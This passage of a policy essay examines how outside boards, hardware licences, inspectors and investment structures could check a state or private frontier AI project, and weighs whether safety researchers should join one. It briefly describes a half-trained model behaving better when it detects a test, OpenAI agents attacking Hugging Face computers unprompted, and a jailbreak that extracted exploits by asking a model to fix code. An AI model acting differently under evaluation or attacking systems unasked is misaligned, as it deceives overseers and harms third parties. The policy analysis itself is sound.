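Most of these conditions depend on people a president can dismiss or replace. In 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Hastings-Woodhouse considers perhaps the closest existing model for her board's powers. Congress and the courts are safer from dismissal, but they work slowly and would know little about a secret project unless someone told them.

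Verification is the only condition that can work even if no American official opposes the president. But the penalty for violating it is a renewed race, which would hurt everyone, including the advocates who asked for verification.

### How an outside power to halt training might work

Suppose Congress creates a board of five Senate-confirmed experts and forbids the project to start or restart a large training run without four of their votes. An engineer notices that a half-trained model behaves better when it seems to detect a test. She calls the duty officer, who stops the run, and the board receives her report that day. A week later the technical team presents its safety case. Only three members accept it, so the run stays off. The president, whose advisers say that China is three months behind, orders a restart.

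If the law lets training continue unless the board objects, the president can keep it going by dismissing members until too few remain to object. If training needs approval from four-fifths of the members present, he can dismiss the two sceptics and proceed with the other three. If the law instead requires four votes from the five seats, those three would leave him one short, and he would need the Senate to confirm a new member, which a friendly Senate might do within weeks. If courts stopped him from dismissing members, and one seat came open each year, he might have to wait up to four years for a sceptic's term to end.

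He could also ignore the vote and order the duty officer to restart the run. An officer who refused might be replaced by someone more obedient, so the board would need its own way to detect a restart. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving it the same access to data centres, information and staff that on-site contractors have. Its inspectors could then see the chips running, or might detect the restart from the electricity meter alone.

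Next the board would go to court. It would need its own lawyers because the Justice Department, which usually represents federal agencies, answers to the president. Judges might still accept a claim of urgent national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case. Congress could strengthen the board's case by forbidding any spending on an unapproved run. Engineers and accountants might then hesitate to obey the president, since they could face investigation after he left office.

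Hardware could help enforce the halt. Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. If the board issued 30-day licences, it could stop a disobedient project by declining to renew them. The president could then continue training for at most 30 days unless he seized the board's keys or had engineers defeat the locks. Weekly licences would cut that to seven days, but missed renewals could interrupt legitimate work more often. RAND, a research organisation, found such mechanisms possible in principle but thought they might take several years to develop and deploy, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. A project that began in 2027 would probably have to rely on law and staff to enforce a halt at first.

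Even a fully effective halt would cover only training. If the project already had a model capable of dangerous research, the president could keep using it while the board debated whether to allow the next one. The board would therefore need to license the use of powerful models too.

### The problem of timing

Advocates have the most influence before the project exists, when officials may want their endorsement to reassure undecided senators and may need safety researchers to join. Once Congress has voted and the researchers have joined, the advocates have little left to withhold. But a breach of the safety conditions would matter most in the project's final months, when the AI was most capable. Mining companies face a similar problem, since a government may promise low taxes to attract a mine and raise them once the company has dug it.

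Automation makes the problem worse by weakening researchers' threat to resign. Suppose a project has 400 researchers, 100 of whom would resign if the government broke its promises. At first those 100 do a quarter of the research, so losing them would hurt the project. Once AI does 90 percent of the research, they do only 2.5 percent, even if the government has kept its promises so far.

It could help if Congress required the project to seat its board, appoint its auditors and test its pause procedure before it received money for the first large training run. The atomic scientists won their conditions only after the bomb existed, and waiting until superintelligence exists may be too late.

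Congress could also make the project's legal authority expire every six months unless legislators vote to renew it. A project that needed 20 months, as in the earlier calculation of the lead, would then require votes in months 6, 12 and 18. Each vote would restore some of the advocates' influence. But legislators who had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and feared China, might renew the authority with little debate.

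Securing safety conditions also depends on the president wanting something from Congress. If he could start a project with existing money and emergency powers, advocates would have much less to offer in exchange for those conditions, and he could veto a law that restricted him.

### Conditions that could outlast the bargain

Forethought points out that a project's internal rules are easier to adopt than laws, but also easier to drop. One of its reasons for thinking safeguards might survive is that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. This argument works when the government buys AI from private companies, but it fails for a state project that controls its own supplier.

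A better reason to expect safety conditions to last is that removing a safeguard can hurt powerful people, who will then defend it. If members of both parties, allied governments and private companies all had access to the project's models, each would lose something when the president cut them off. Conditions that give a senator or an ally something to defend may therefore last longer than those that protect only the general public. Safeguards are also more likely to survive if they slow research very little. An official can hardly justify scrapping a check that slows research by 1 percent, but one that slows it by 20 percent will face opposition from the start.

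Forethought adds that some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance. Even safeguards that a determined president could remove might deter those leaders.

Hardware could enforce a condition that the president cannot override. In Kokotajlo's plan for a deal between the United States and China, each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without starting a war. If the deal broke down, both countries would return to roughly the computing power they had when they signed it. A president would be unlikely to give China a switch without getting one in return, so this condition suits a treaty better than an American bill.

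Safeguards that rely on staff are the easiest to arrange but probably the first to fail. Contracts could give researchers the right to refuse unsafe work, and rules could require two people from different teams to approve any change to a model. These protections work only as long as the project needs people. Forethought wants employees to keep their influence even after AI could replace them, but that would require a separate rule, with someone specifically responsible for enforcing it.

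### What researchers have said they would accept

Aschenbrenner presents Senate-confirmed officials and an alliance of democracies as features of a good project, but does not say that he would oppose a project without them.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar come closer to stating conditions in Forethought's report on coups. If other risks make a single project necessary, they want it to centralize as little as possible, preferably as a partnership with private companies. It should have outside oversight, formal rules against using AI for the gain of a person or party, and a structure in which "no one individual has too much unilateral decision-making power". In its earlier paper, Forethought doubted that such limits would last and asked what would stop a project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power".

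Kokotajlo opposes a single state project because he objects to AI controlled by "a few CEOs, or maybe one president". AI 2040, a plan by his team at the AI Futures Project, relies on governments to ban runaway automated research and check on each other. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. His team calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like it will happen.

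None of these writers names a date or event that would end their support. An official could accept that support and then drop the conditions one by one, without ever reaching a point at which the writers had promised to withdraw it.

### Whether conditional support stays conditional

A sceptic would say that governments usually take the support and ignore the conditions. Officials can quote an endorsement and leave out the conditions attached to it. The commission that called for an AGI Manhattan Project in 2024 did not say who could halt it. Supporters who work with the project also have reasons to stay when it breaches their conditions, since each breach looks too small to justify resigning and anyone who leaves gives up the chance to prevent the next one.

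In *Principles for the AGI Race*, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders considers this problem by asking what he would have done as a scientist working on the atomic bomb. He likes to think he would have resigned like Joseph Rotblat or signed Szilard's petition, but admits he does not know. His doubt seems reasonable, given how few physicists left the project when the German threat disappeared.

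A more recent example is Anthropic's safety policy. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an early version that implied the company would pause if it could not show that its models were safe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. She counts it as an advantage of a state project that it would have no American competitor to use as an excuse, but it could still use China as one.

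Advocates could make themselves more likely to withdraw support by deciding the terms in advance. A group might publish a letter saying that its support ends on 1 June unless the Senate has confirmed four board members, or on the day any large training run starts without a vote. Someone with no job or funding from the project should decide whether a breach has occurred. The letter would protect the group's credibility, but withdrawing late would probably not stop the project.

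The group therefore has to judge the odds before offering support. Let *h* be the chance that the conditions hold, *G* the gain over private development if they do, and *B* the loss if they fail. Leaving aside the cost of the campaign, helping to bring about a project is worthwhile when *h* is greater than *B* ÷ (*G* + *B*). If *G* is 10 and *B* is 20, *h* must be greater than two in three. Three essential conditions with an independent 90 percent chance each would meet that threshold, because all three would hold 73 percent of the time. At 85 percent each, all three would hold only 61 percent of the time, which is too low. In practice the chances are correlated, since a president who respects the board will probably respect the auditors too. If all three conditions always held or failed together, an 85 percent chance would be enough.

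## Forms of state involvement short of nationalization

Advocates who doubt that a president would honour the conditions of a state project can call for more limited state involvement. The government could test models and block dangerous ones, decide who may use them, own stakes in the companies, or share control with allied countries, while private engineers kept building the AI. These arrangements reduce different dangers, and some would give officials much of what they need for a takeover.

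### Levers on an AI company

The table sets out the main levers that a government can pull without taking over a frontier developer.

| Lever | What the state gains | What stays private | Main risk it reduces | How it could slide into full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and regular reports | Early knowledge of models and incidents | All decisions | Officials hearing of a danger too late | Inspectors start to give instructions |
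| Board seats, approval of executives | A vote or veto inside the company | Most shares and daily work | A reckless chief executive | Officials gain a majority on the board |
| Permits for training | Power to stop a training run | Choice of research and products | Loss of control of AI | Officials license only one developer |
| Limits on customers and uses | Power to decide who gets a model | Weights, staff and training | Misuse | The government becomes the only permitted customer |
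| Chip registers, caps and allocation | Power over who can train large models | Model design | Secret or runaway training | Officials give all the chips to one project |
| Security clearances, secret research | Power to exclude people | Pay and management | Theft of weights and ideas | Staff can work only on the government's terms |

By early December 2026, officials had mostly used controls on customers and chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022. According to Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, the Commerce Department was deciding in May 2026 who could use the most powerful model of the time, and was fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. The June directive against Anthropic restricted staff as well as customers. Several developers let a government centre test their models under voluntary agreements, which is a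 weak form of inspection. Officials have not publicly joined a developer's board, required a permit for a training run or rationed chips inside the United States.

Inspection alone is ordinary regulation, and people who accept it for aircraft may object if an advocate calls it soft nationalization. The term fits better when the government combines several controls. If a company needs a permit to train models, government approval for each customer and a security clearance for each engineer, its managers decide very little, even though its shareholders still own it.

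### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The June directive caused the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although it barred only foreign nationals and did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off. Zvi describes what led to it in *AI #173*. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards. Officials phoned Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, and they complained that he did not take the problem seriously enough. The export controls arrived at 5:23 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

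According to Zvi, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix some code. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, and someone who sees the fix can work out how to exploit the original code. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 easily found the same flaws. The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Zvi thought this was impossible, because a model that writes secure code well must also know what makes code insecure. He criticized the decision, and officials may have known more than they published. But the restrictions ended after Anthropic promised to work with officials on standards for future models, a different condition from fixing the jailbreak.

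For 18 days the government decided who could use two finished models, while Anthropic kept its weights, staff and research. The order may have reduced the risk of cyberattacks a little, though customers could still use other models with the same ability. It also set a worrying precedent, because officials acted without publishing a test or stating a standard that Anthropic could have tried to meet. They could do the same to a company that annoyed them for some other reason.

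### Mandatory testing with power to block

In June, two days before the directive, Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asking for the government to have the power to block models, but under fixed rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted Trump's executive order on AI to go further and make testing compulsory. Qualified outside testers would check models for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency could then block a model or withdraw it from sale, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

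Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover only the largest developers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, these are companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator. The government would review the thresholds every year, since dangerous models will probably need less computing power as methods improve.

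Such a law would give the state a veto over models and leave the companies to choose their research, staff and customers. It would mainly reduce misuse and loss of control. It would do less to prevent power concentration, because a chief executive could still keep an approved model for private use unless the law also covered internal use. The veto could also lead to a monopoly. If an agency kept approving one developer's models and refusing the others', the approved developer would become something close to a national project without a vote in Congress.

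### Amodei's essays and the Altman–Brockman memo

Amodei's two later essays mix proposals for law with things Anthropic says it will do anyway. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

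He proposed three steps, and Anthropic could take only the first alone. It promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. The second was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Antitrust law may forbid rivals to make such agreements, so this step needs the government's permission. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express says he asked for a waiver. The third was to try to coordinate with China, in four levels that range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

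The 30 November essay turned to legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the five principles and Anthropic's voluntary measures in some detail. The table lists the main proposals beside what the company already does.

| Subject | Amodei's proposal for law | What Anthropic does without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Regulators can block release, training or internal use | Tests its own models |
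| Outside evaluators | Every frontier developer gives them employee-like access | Has begun working with some |
| Using a new model to build the next | Wait 60 to 90 days, longer if an agency says so | Waits 14 days |
| Pace of progress | An agency blocks models above set abilities unless safety has kept up | Delayed one training run by at least six weeks |

The law would exempt smaller companies. States could pass stricter rules, and a company that complied could still face lawsuits for harm. Amodei gives no numerical thresholds for the abilities that would trigger a block, though how much the law slowed anyone down would depend on them.

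Of the two waiting periods, the 90-day one would delay the next model much more. Suppose a new model lets a company build its successor in 2 months instead of 6. If the company must wait 90 days before using the new model to build the successor, it does half the work in the first 3 months and the other half in 1 month, so the successor takes 4 months. A 14-day wait adds only about 9 days to the original 2 months. Safety work is exempt from both waits, so safety researchers would have the new model to themselves during that time.

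Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, and outsiders can do little to check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the delayed training run or will see the day it starts. Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, five weeks before the essay. The blog accepts that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that embedded evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. He supports compulsory risk reports but expects that an unwilling company could technically meet the legal requirement with a report that tells regulators little.

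Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo a few hours after Amodei's second essay. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the memo sets out two principles. Developers should agree on how far superintelligence may surpass human abilities, and raise that limit as safety methods improve. Each developer should also show that it has adequate safeguards before its models cross the next threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. For its part, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at some competitive disadvantage, and published figures on its progress.

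OpenAI's memo proposes shared standards, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that it leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what governments would do. The proposed measure is also weak. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without appearing to approach a limit. A regulator would need to run its own tests, but the memo does not provide for a regulator.

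### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord of 29 September 2026 is the Trump administration's alternative to a testing law. Companies promised to follow safety principles that Trump called "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026). The accord sets no penalty for breaking that promise, though a company that did so would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Amodei says the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The government gains some information about the companies' safety work, but the companies still make every decision, including whether to keep taking part.

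The Super Intelligence Force has no announced power to stop a training run, but its head, Jay Clayton, speaks as if he can give companies instructions. He said that after the visa application incident, officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may treat such a request as an order. MeriTalk reports that Clayton wants the government to know about each step in AI development without holding companies back.

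The Force's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027, one day after the companies' deadline for minimum internal controls, so it will have to make them before anyone knows whether the controls work. The compulsory incident reports it is considering would at least give it better evidence than the companies' own accounts when it judges them later. The reports could also move the government towards state control, since officials could use a record of alarming incidents to support a request for emergency powers. That risk is a poor reason to leave incidents unreported, because officials would otherwise have to act on rumour.

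### Shares with and without votes

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* notes that OpenAI did not say where the fund's money would come from. Later proposals range from the 5 percent stake under discussion in June to Senator Sanders's public fund, which would own half the stock and vote its shares.

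A government's influence over a company depends less on the percentage of shares it owns than on the votes those shares carry. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) gives an example in which shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If a company had 900, 90 and 10 shares of these kinds, respectively, there would be 11,800 votes in total. Assuming every share earned the same profit, a government that owned 500 of the one-vote shares would get half the profits and about 4 percent of the votes. If it owned only the ten shares with 1,000 votes each, it would get 1 percent of the profits and about 85 percent of the votes.

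A nonvoting 5 percent stake would spread only a little of the wealth from AI. If a company paid out $100 billion a year, 5 percent of that would come to about $15 for each American. The stake would do nothing directly for safety, because the company would still make all its own decisions. The government could gain control later if the company got into trouble and the government offered a rescue in exchange for voting shares.

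Sanders's proposal would give the state significant influence over a reckless chief executive. A fund with half the votes could block almost anything that needs shareholders' approval, and one more share would give it control, so his plan comes close to nationalization. How the plan affected the concentration of power would depend on who appointed the fund's directors. If the president could appoint and dismiss them, he would have direct influence over all the leading developers, even though they remained separate companies.

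### Open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would use share ownership to make nationalization less likely. In his model, one or more companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including America's rivals, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. He thinks present arrangements are already fairly close to this. He offers the model for comparison with other plans and says he does not hold it with much conviction.

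Bostrom describes an arrangement in which the American government could forbid a product, stop development until a company met safety standards, and vet technical staff. But it would promise not to nationalize the companies, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreign shareholders to sell. He calls the result a kind of dual veto, because the government could block a product and a company could refuse to build one the government wanted.

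Both sides used something like this veto in 2026, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and the government later blocked two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic suffered much more for using its veto than the government did, because the Pentagon responded with the supply-chain designation. A dual veto also fails when both sides want the same dangerous thing, for example if a president and a chief executive agreed to rig an election with AI.

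Bostrom also argues that his model would be more inclusive than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans had equal stakes in a state project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For global share ownership, it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and a small shareholder in Kenya would have no more practical influence on a training run than a voter in Ohio. Wide ownership is more useful for protecting the company than for including people, since rich and well-connected investors in many countries would lose money if the government seized it.

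In *AI #132 Part 2*, Zvi (2025) doubts that the American government would keep a promise to leave the companies alone. The government had just taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, which he sees as evidence that it will ignore norms and earlier agreements even in ordinary times. With AGI close, he sees no reason for an investor to trust it. He still thinks better corporate governance and a government framework for responsible AI would improve on the present situation.

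Part of Bostrom's answer does not depend on trust. Companies could keep data centres and weights in several countries, and foreign governments could hold keys to the American machines. Suppose nine countries each hold a key, and the data centres run as long as at least four countries keep sending a signal. Six countries would then have to stop signalling to shut the machines down after a seizure. This would still work after a broken promise, though Congress is unlikely to let foreign governments switch off American data centres. It would also be a problem for safety, because machines and weights that a president cannot easily seize are also harder for an American regulator to stop.

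### A partnership with allies

Governments and companies could also own an AGI venture together. Bostrom allows for a version in which the United States licenses a single company that is run as a public-private partnership and remains open to foreign investors. An allied partnership would give other democracies formal votes as well, in line with the alliance Aschenbrenner wanted.

The closest precedent is probably Intelsat, the consortium that built a worldwide satellite network from the 1960s. Member countries held shares and voted largely in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it. A second chamber gave each country one vote, and some decisions needed a supermajority. The United States dominated Intelsat at first but gradually lost influence to the other members. Private firms did contract work for it. The Soviet Union responded with its own network, Intersputnik,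 so sharing control among friendly countries did not end competition with a rival state.

In an AGI venture of this kind, governments would decide on goals and safety rules, and companies would supply the engineers, the machines and some of the money. Its main advantage is that no president could change the rules alone. Bostrom thinks that a treaty would take a long time to negotiate and that developers would rather run their own projects than work as contractors. Employees from many countries would also give spies more opportunities.

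The partnership would become an American state project if the host government took over the staff and weights on its soil. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off even though it had helped start the Manhattan Project. Allies would be in a stronger position with AI, because Taiwanese factories use Dutch machines to make the most advanced chips. They could refuse to supply a project that had shut them out. This would hurt the project within months, though perhaps too late if it was nearly finished.

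### What AI 2040 asks of governments

Under Plan A in *AI 2040*, governments would restrain AI research and inspect each other's data centres, but companies would still develop and sell AI. This would reduce the risks of losing control of AI and of concentrating power.

The AI Futures Project would start with a pause. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants AI research to stop as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard for an international slowdown such as Plan A. Lifland disagrees with Amodei's apparent belief that a slowdown in the United States alone could make the risks very small. He thinks alignment needs many extra years, far longer than the American lead over China.

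AI Futures Project's preferred rule for the United States would limit the risk each company creates. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that independent assessors estimate that risk and that the government enforce a maximum, for example an existential risk of less than 1 percent a month. A company at that limit would create a risk of about 11 percent over a year, and three such companies about 30 percent if their risks were independent. A limit meant to last until 2040 would have to be far lower, and nobody can yet measure risk that precisely. The group admits that the rule would need preparation and might be hard to carry out well.

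Inspectors would also have to work inside the data centres. The New Indian Express observes that, from the outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one where it is answering questions about recipes. Assessors would need to know when a company was using AI to automate AI research, so they would have to watch much of its daily work.

Plan A could also turn into government consolidation at this point. If talks with China failed, Lifland would have American companies resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the United States tried to slow China down. By then the government would have inspectors in every large data centre and experience of stopping all the developers at once. Officials who wanted to win the race could merge the companies far more easily than they could in 2026.

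### Stable arrangement or step towards consolidation

Partial control can last for decades. Lockheed Martin and other American defence contractors have private shareholders, although the government is their main customer, places staff in their plants, vets their employees and limits foreign ownership. Bostrom notes that these companies protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. He expects AI companies to be easier targets, because they may make enormous profits with few employees and be blamed for lost jobs.

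Even state ownership can be temporary. The US government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009 and had sold its last shares by the end of 2013. But it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and still had it more than fifteen years later. They were harder to let go than General Motors because much of the housing market depended on the government's backing. An AI company that ran military systems would probably be similarly hard to let go.

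Whether a measure satisfies officials depends on what worries them. Limits on customers may be enough if they fear misuse, and a wealth fund may be enough if voters want a share of the profits. Only better security and chip controls give the United States a bigger lead over China, and some of these measures slow American companies down. An administration that cares mostly about the race would therefore still have a reason to pool the developers' chips and staff.

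The most important distinction is between a power to forbid and a power to command. An agency that can only block dangerous models cannot make a company build a weapon. But if it can block a model for any reason, officials can withhold approval until the company does what they want on another matter. Emil Michael's threat to use export controls against uncooperative AI companies shows how easily this could happen. A testing law could make it harder by listing the permitted grounds for blocking a model, requiring written reasons within a fixed number of days, and giving the decision to an agency outside the Pentagon. Courts might still defer to the president on national security, but the law would give them a standard to apply, which the June directive did not.

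Speed is the hardest problem for all of these arrangements. Bostrom compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which commanders cannot run by issuing regulations. He concludes that effective oversight may require the government and the company to work unusually closely, with senior officials meeting regularly or government representatives placed inside the company. That would bring the president closest to the AI just as it became powerful enough to help him keep control. Rules Congress passed beforehand would be more likely to hold than rules officials improvised at such meetings. Wiblin thinks a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs, and suggests attaching AI provisions to must-pass legislation, which Trump would find harder to veto.

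## Whether safety researchers should join a state AGI project

Boards, inspectors and permit offices all need people who understand frontier models, and a state AGI project would need far more of them. A safety researcher who joined such a project would get access that no outsider has, but secrecy rules would take away most of the ways she could object if it went wrong.

### What an insider gains and gives up

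A safety researcher inside the project can study a model months before the public hears of it. She can search its training data, alter its weights to see what changes, and rerun a test the same day if the result looks suspicious. Private companies have been slow to give outside evaluators this kind of access, even after promising it.

A safety researcher who joins may also meet the people who make the decisions. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Over a single weekend, the advisers met the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a senior State Department official and the commission's intelligence specialist (General Advisory Committee 1949), meetings that no outside critic could have arranged.

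But she could no longer publish freely. If she found a way to detect deception in a model, researchers elsewhere could not use it or check it for mistakes. She could not criticise the project in public, and her threat to resign would carry less weight. Normally, when a researcher resigns, the employer loses a skilled worker and is somewhat embarrassed. Under secrecy rules the public may never learn why she left, and once AI does most of the research, the project may have little need for her skills.

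### The difference one hire makes

If a safety researcher turns down a job at a state AGI project, someone else will probably take it, so her effect is the difference between her work and that person's. That includes any difference in how much they speed up the project. For example, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. It made models follow instructions better and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

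Suppose a safety researcher's work on the project would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points, but her skill would also make the project finish 10 days sooner. Each day sooner raises the risk by 0.005 points because it leaves less time for safety work, so overall she would lower the risk by 0.05 points. A typical candidate's work would lower the risk by 0.06 points and speed the project up by 4 days, for an overall reduction of 0.04 points. A fast engineer with little interest in safety would lower it by 0.02 points but speed the project up by 12 days, for an overall increase of 0.04 points. The benefit of her joining therefore depends heavily on who would otherwise get the job. With these made-up numbers, she lowers the risk by 0.01 points if she takes the typical candidate's place and by 0.09 points if she takes the engineer's.

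| Who would have the job otherwise | Her extra safety work (points) | Days sooner because of her | Risk from finishing sooner (points) | Net fall in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.10 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A typical candidate | 0.04 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| A fast, careless engineer | 0.08 | −2 | −0.01 | 0.09 |

The researcher does the most good by keeping out the careless engineer, and very little by replacing a typical candidate. If each lost day raises the risk by 0.01 points instead, replacing the typical candidate raises it by 0.02 points. She also has to subtract what she would have achieved elsewhere. If she could lower the risk by 0.03 points by advising Congress, she should join the project only when the post would otherwise stay empty or go to the careless engineer.

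The harm from a safety researcher speeding up the project disappears if officials use the saved days for testing, but she would have no control over that. She can reduce the harm by choosing a post in auditing or security, where her work does little to improve the model's abilities. If someone else would do the work anyway, as people who join dangerous projects often say, then someone else might do much of the safety work too.

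### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, began working on a bomb in Liverpool in 1939 because he thought it might deter Hitler from using one. He reached Los Alamos early in 1944. By Rotblat's account, General Groves remarked over dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked but stayed, since he could not rule out a German bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him in October that the Germans were not working on one. Rotblat then decided to leave.

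Security officers showed Chadwick a thick file that accused Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat says in *Rotblat Account* that he easily disproved it, because the agents had given dates for conversations they invented. The head of security admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. The New York Review of Books reports that officials threatened him with arrest if he did. He told his colleagues he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

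His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the Army tested seven months later. He could not set an example for the other scientists, because they did not know he was objecting.

Rotblat's resignation, the most famous from the bomb project, may not have been entirely his choice. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks Chadwick also had diplomatic reasons to remove people without British citizenship from his team. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship.

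Rotblat achieved much more after he left. He moved into medical physics and helped organise the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the uses and dangers of atomic energy. He was central to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards, and he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But leaving also harmed him, since the United States barred him until 1964 over the spying accusation, according to the Nuclear Museum. He did not publish his reasons for leaving until 1985.

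### Oppenheimer stays

Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war and then chaired the commission's General Advisory Committee. In October 1949 all eight members at the meeting opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and thought that existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke it.

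The same report urged the commission to make atomic weapons available for battlefield use and to study how to produce more bomb material. Oppenheimer had to work on other weapons to have influence, although he may have thought them necessary anyway.

In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement, but its report stayed secret until the 1970s, so voters could not read its arguments at the time. Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* concluded in 1975 that the committee had been basically correct. This is debatable, since the committee doubted that the Soviet Union would necessarily have such a bomb within a decade, and the Soviets tested one in 1955.

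In December 1953 President Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets. A security board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his past Communist associations and his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to end. The energy secretary voided the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer died.

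At the hearing, officials brought up a letter that Groves had sent to the commission's chairman in 1946. Wellerstein recounts that Groves admitted in it to clearing some people despite doubts about their loyalty, because the project needed their knowledge, and said he saw no reason why the commission could not now remove them. The letter apparently did not refer to Oppenheimer, but it suggests a risk for AI researchers who join a state project. Its leaders may tolerate a researcher's objections while they need her skills, then judge her a security risk when they no longer need them.

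Oppenheimer had far more access than Rotblat and used it to argue against the hydrogen bomb with the people in charge. He failed to stop it, and losing his clearance ended his career as a government adviser. Neither man's choice changed the main decision about a weapon. Rotblat did keep his freedom to campaign, which is a reason to value work outside a project, though few people who resign go on to found anything like Pugwash.

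### Government testers and company resignations

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Geoffrey Irving moved from Google DeepMind to the British institute. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings. These researchers gave governments technical skill that few officials had. But the American institute could not block a release, and in 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Joining a testing institute is also easier to justify than joining a state project, because the institute's staff do not build the models they test.

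Resignations have had narrower results. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI broke up his team, and he joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a month earlier, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose valuable shares. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. That made it easier for other former employees to speak, but there is no sign that either resignation slowed OpenAI down. Bad press would be much less likely to make a government release former staff from a secrecy agreement.

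### The Pacing the Frontier letter

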